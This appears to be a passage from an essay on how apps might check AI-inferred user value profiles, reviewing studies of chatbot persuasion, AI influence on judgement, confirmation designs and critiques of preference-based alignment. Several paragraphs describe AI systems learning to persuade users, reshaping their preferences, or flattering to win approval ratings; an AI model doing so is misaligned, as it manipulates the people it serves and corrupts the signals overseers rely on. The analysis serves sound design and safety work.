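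The chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway. Someone who gives an act an 8 on a day when they judge harshly will probably rate it lower the next time. The neutral condition doesn't fully control for this drift, because it averaged high and low ratings, whose drifts would partly cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out drift as the explanation.

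The study also concludes that people were unaware of the influence, because they found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing. These ratings don't establish that, since a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing a case and still like it just as much. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the offenders was less consistent, so the conversations may have changed particular ratings more than the underlying values named in the study's title.

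Teng and colleagues told their chatbot to persuade, but Carroll and colleagues explain how a system could learn to persuade without being told to. The persistence of the persuasion is the most problematic result for a confirmation step, because if an app had persuaded Ruth to accept its estimate, she might well confirm it again two weeks later.

### Better ways to ask

Designers can ask for the user's answer before the app can influence it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) shows how much seeing an AI's answer can matter. People saw a group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether it looked more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They switched 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. In a separate test where they saw nobody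 else's answer, they switched 4% of the time.

However, asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's protects only their first answers. This AI called 65% of the groups of faces sad when only half were. People called 50% of the groups sad before they had seen any of its answers, and 61% by the last block of trials, even though they still gave their own answer first each time. Deferring to a machine makes more sense for blurry impressions of faces than for one's own wishes. Still, an app that shows Ruth a new profile every week can't treat her later answers as independent of the earlier profiles.

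A second improvement is to offer alternatives. Suppose the app shows Ruth four profiles, its own estimate and three from other renters, and that people pick a faithful profile out of such a set 70% of the time. If the app's estimate is false and looks no better than the others, they will pick it 25% of the time. A pick is therefore 2.8 times as likely when the estimate is faithful, which raises the probability that it is faithful from 60% to 81%. A plain yes raises it to only 73% if people accept half of all false profiles, although people miss their own profile more often when choosing among four. The alternatives should include "none of these", and Ruth should see flats that rank differently under the four profiles.

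The app could also plant false profiles to find out how carefully a particular user checks. Say that it shows Ruth three, and that before seeing her answers the designers consider every rate of false acceptance from 0% to 100% equally likely. If she rejects all three, their estimate of her rate falls to 20%, and a later yes from her raises 60% to 87%. If she accepts all three, the estimate rises to 80%, and her yes raises 60% only to 63%. (Both figures assume that she accepts 90% of faithful profiles.)

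The planted profiles must be about as wrong as the app's real mistakes. If they were more obviously wrong, nearly everyone would reject them and look careful. Planted profiles can also do harm, because false answers shifted people's political views for at least a week. The app would therefore have to reveal them quickly, and users who know about them may then start to reject faithful profiles too. The reversed rules in the Ohio experiment were a gentler check, since nobody had to believe the rules described them.

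Showing users the evidence behind a profile, such as the original messages, can make a yes less informative. Suppose it raises acceptance of faithful profiles from 90% to 95% and of false ones from 50% to 70%. If a profile has a 60% chance of being faithful before the user answers, a yes now raises that chance to only 67%, compared with 73% without the evidence. But more users say yes, so a company that measured only agreement would count the change as a success.

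How useful it is to ask again later depends on why people accept false profiles. If each user has an independent 50% chance of missing an error each time they are asked, and accepts a faithful profile 90% of the time, a second yes raises the estimated probability that the profile is faithful from 73% to 83%. But if half of users accept anything and the other half catch every error, those who accepted a false profile once will do so again, and the second yes adds almost no information. Carroll and colleagues raise the worse possibility that someone whose preferences a system has changed will sincerely ask to stay as they are, as Bob would.

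If the second answer differs from the first, the designers still have to decide which one to follow. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that and order fast food. Her later request may be a considered change of mind or the lapse she wanted help avoiding. Knowing what happened in between would help, especially whether the assistant had been soothing her worries about her health. Designers should also vary the order of examples between users, because the order of cases affected even philosophers' judgments.

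With any of these methods, designers should ask separately whether the profile describes the user's choices and whether the user wants it to guide recommendations. They should also leave the answers out of the reward used to train the app. A company can use yeses to estimate how good its profiles are without training the app to get more of them, but choosing between versions of the app by their share of yeses would again favor getting more yeses.

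### What recent value-profile systems measure

Two systems from late 2026 use people's value profiles, but their tests concern matching and prediction. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) builds the profiles from people's answers to questionnaires about themselves. When a user asks for advice, the system picks the two relevant values that matter most to that user and steers a language model's reply toward them. Another language model then rates how strongly the reply expresses each value.

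With the best method, the ranking of values in the replies correlated 0.52 with the ranking in the user's profile, compared with 0.13 for the unmodified model. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose not to ask users whether a reply reflected their values, because they worried that users would confuse this with other qualities of the reply. That worry seems fair, since Forer's students praised a questionnaire for a personality sketch that fitted everyone. But without asking users, the 0.52 correlation doesn't show whether anyone wants advice that follows their profile.

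In one study, 51 participants checked the ratings by judging how strongly replies expressed particular values. The values the system had aimed for scored 4.62 out of 6, compared with 4.44 in ordinary replies, so readers saw a much smaller change than the correlations might suggest. The participants judged only the text and did not say whether they held those values themselves.

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) infers a person's profile from a few survey answers and uses it to predict the rest. On the World Values Survey, the system stopped asking after 6% of the questions and kept 94% of the improvement that the person's full set of answers would have given. The researchers also replaced each person's profile with someone else's. When they tested the profiles without using them to steer a language model, accuracy on this survey was 8.7 percentage points higher with the right profile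 than with another person's.

A confirmation step needs that comparison, but nobody showed the profiles to the people they described. Doing so directly would be hard because each profile is a list of 32 numbers without built-in meanings. However, the researchers found that the main direction in which the profiles steer the language model corresponds to a recognizable value axis. People could accept or reject a description of their position on that axis, shown alongside a stranger's.

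Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that replies matched to someone's values will probably be more persuasive to them. An app with an accurate model of Ruth's values could therefore phrase a false profile in the terms most likely to win her agreement.

### Whether preferences should be the target at all

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects both to how systems ask about preferences and to treating preferences as basic. It argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often for one particular context, so a system that learns only the preferences can't tell when they will carry over to a new situation. Preferences also change, and some come from oppressive or addictive circumstances, so a preference isn't necessarily good to maximize just because a user confirms it.

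They add that people can't always trade one value off against another. Suppose Ruth can't decide between a flat near her mother and a flat near her work. If she were exactly indifferent, $10 off the rent of either would decide her choice. In a hard choice it probably wouldn't, because she has no fixed rate for trading time with her mother against money. The logit model still fits a weight, so the app could ask her to confirm a rate she doesn't have.

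*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) extends the criticism to current training methods, which it says treat preferences and the unexamined values behind them as uniform and unchanging.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align AI systems with standards that suit their roles, rather than with preferences. The people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. A good assistant, in their account, stays uncertain about what its user wants, doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice, and refuses to help its user harm others. It also leaves room for the user's values to change without manipulating them. It would describe the two flats to Ruth, explain what each would mean for her week, and let her choose.

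A defender of preference learning can reply that an assistant must still learn what Ruth wants, even if its goal changes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that an assistant must learn each user's preferences. They also say a single score can work in narrow settings where people are willing to trade values off, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Ruth is probably willing to make such trade-offs in most of her search for a flat. On their view, her $50 or $100 is useful information for an assistant helping her, as long as the assistant doesn't treat it as the thing to maximize.

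The standards for a good assistant also need a source. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using existing methods to train assistants on people's judgments of ideal assistance. Those judgments are open to the same errors as Ruth's yes. If people rate a flattering assistant highly, training on their ratings will teach it to flatter.
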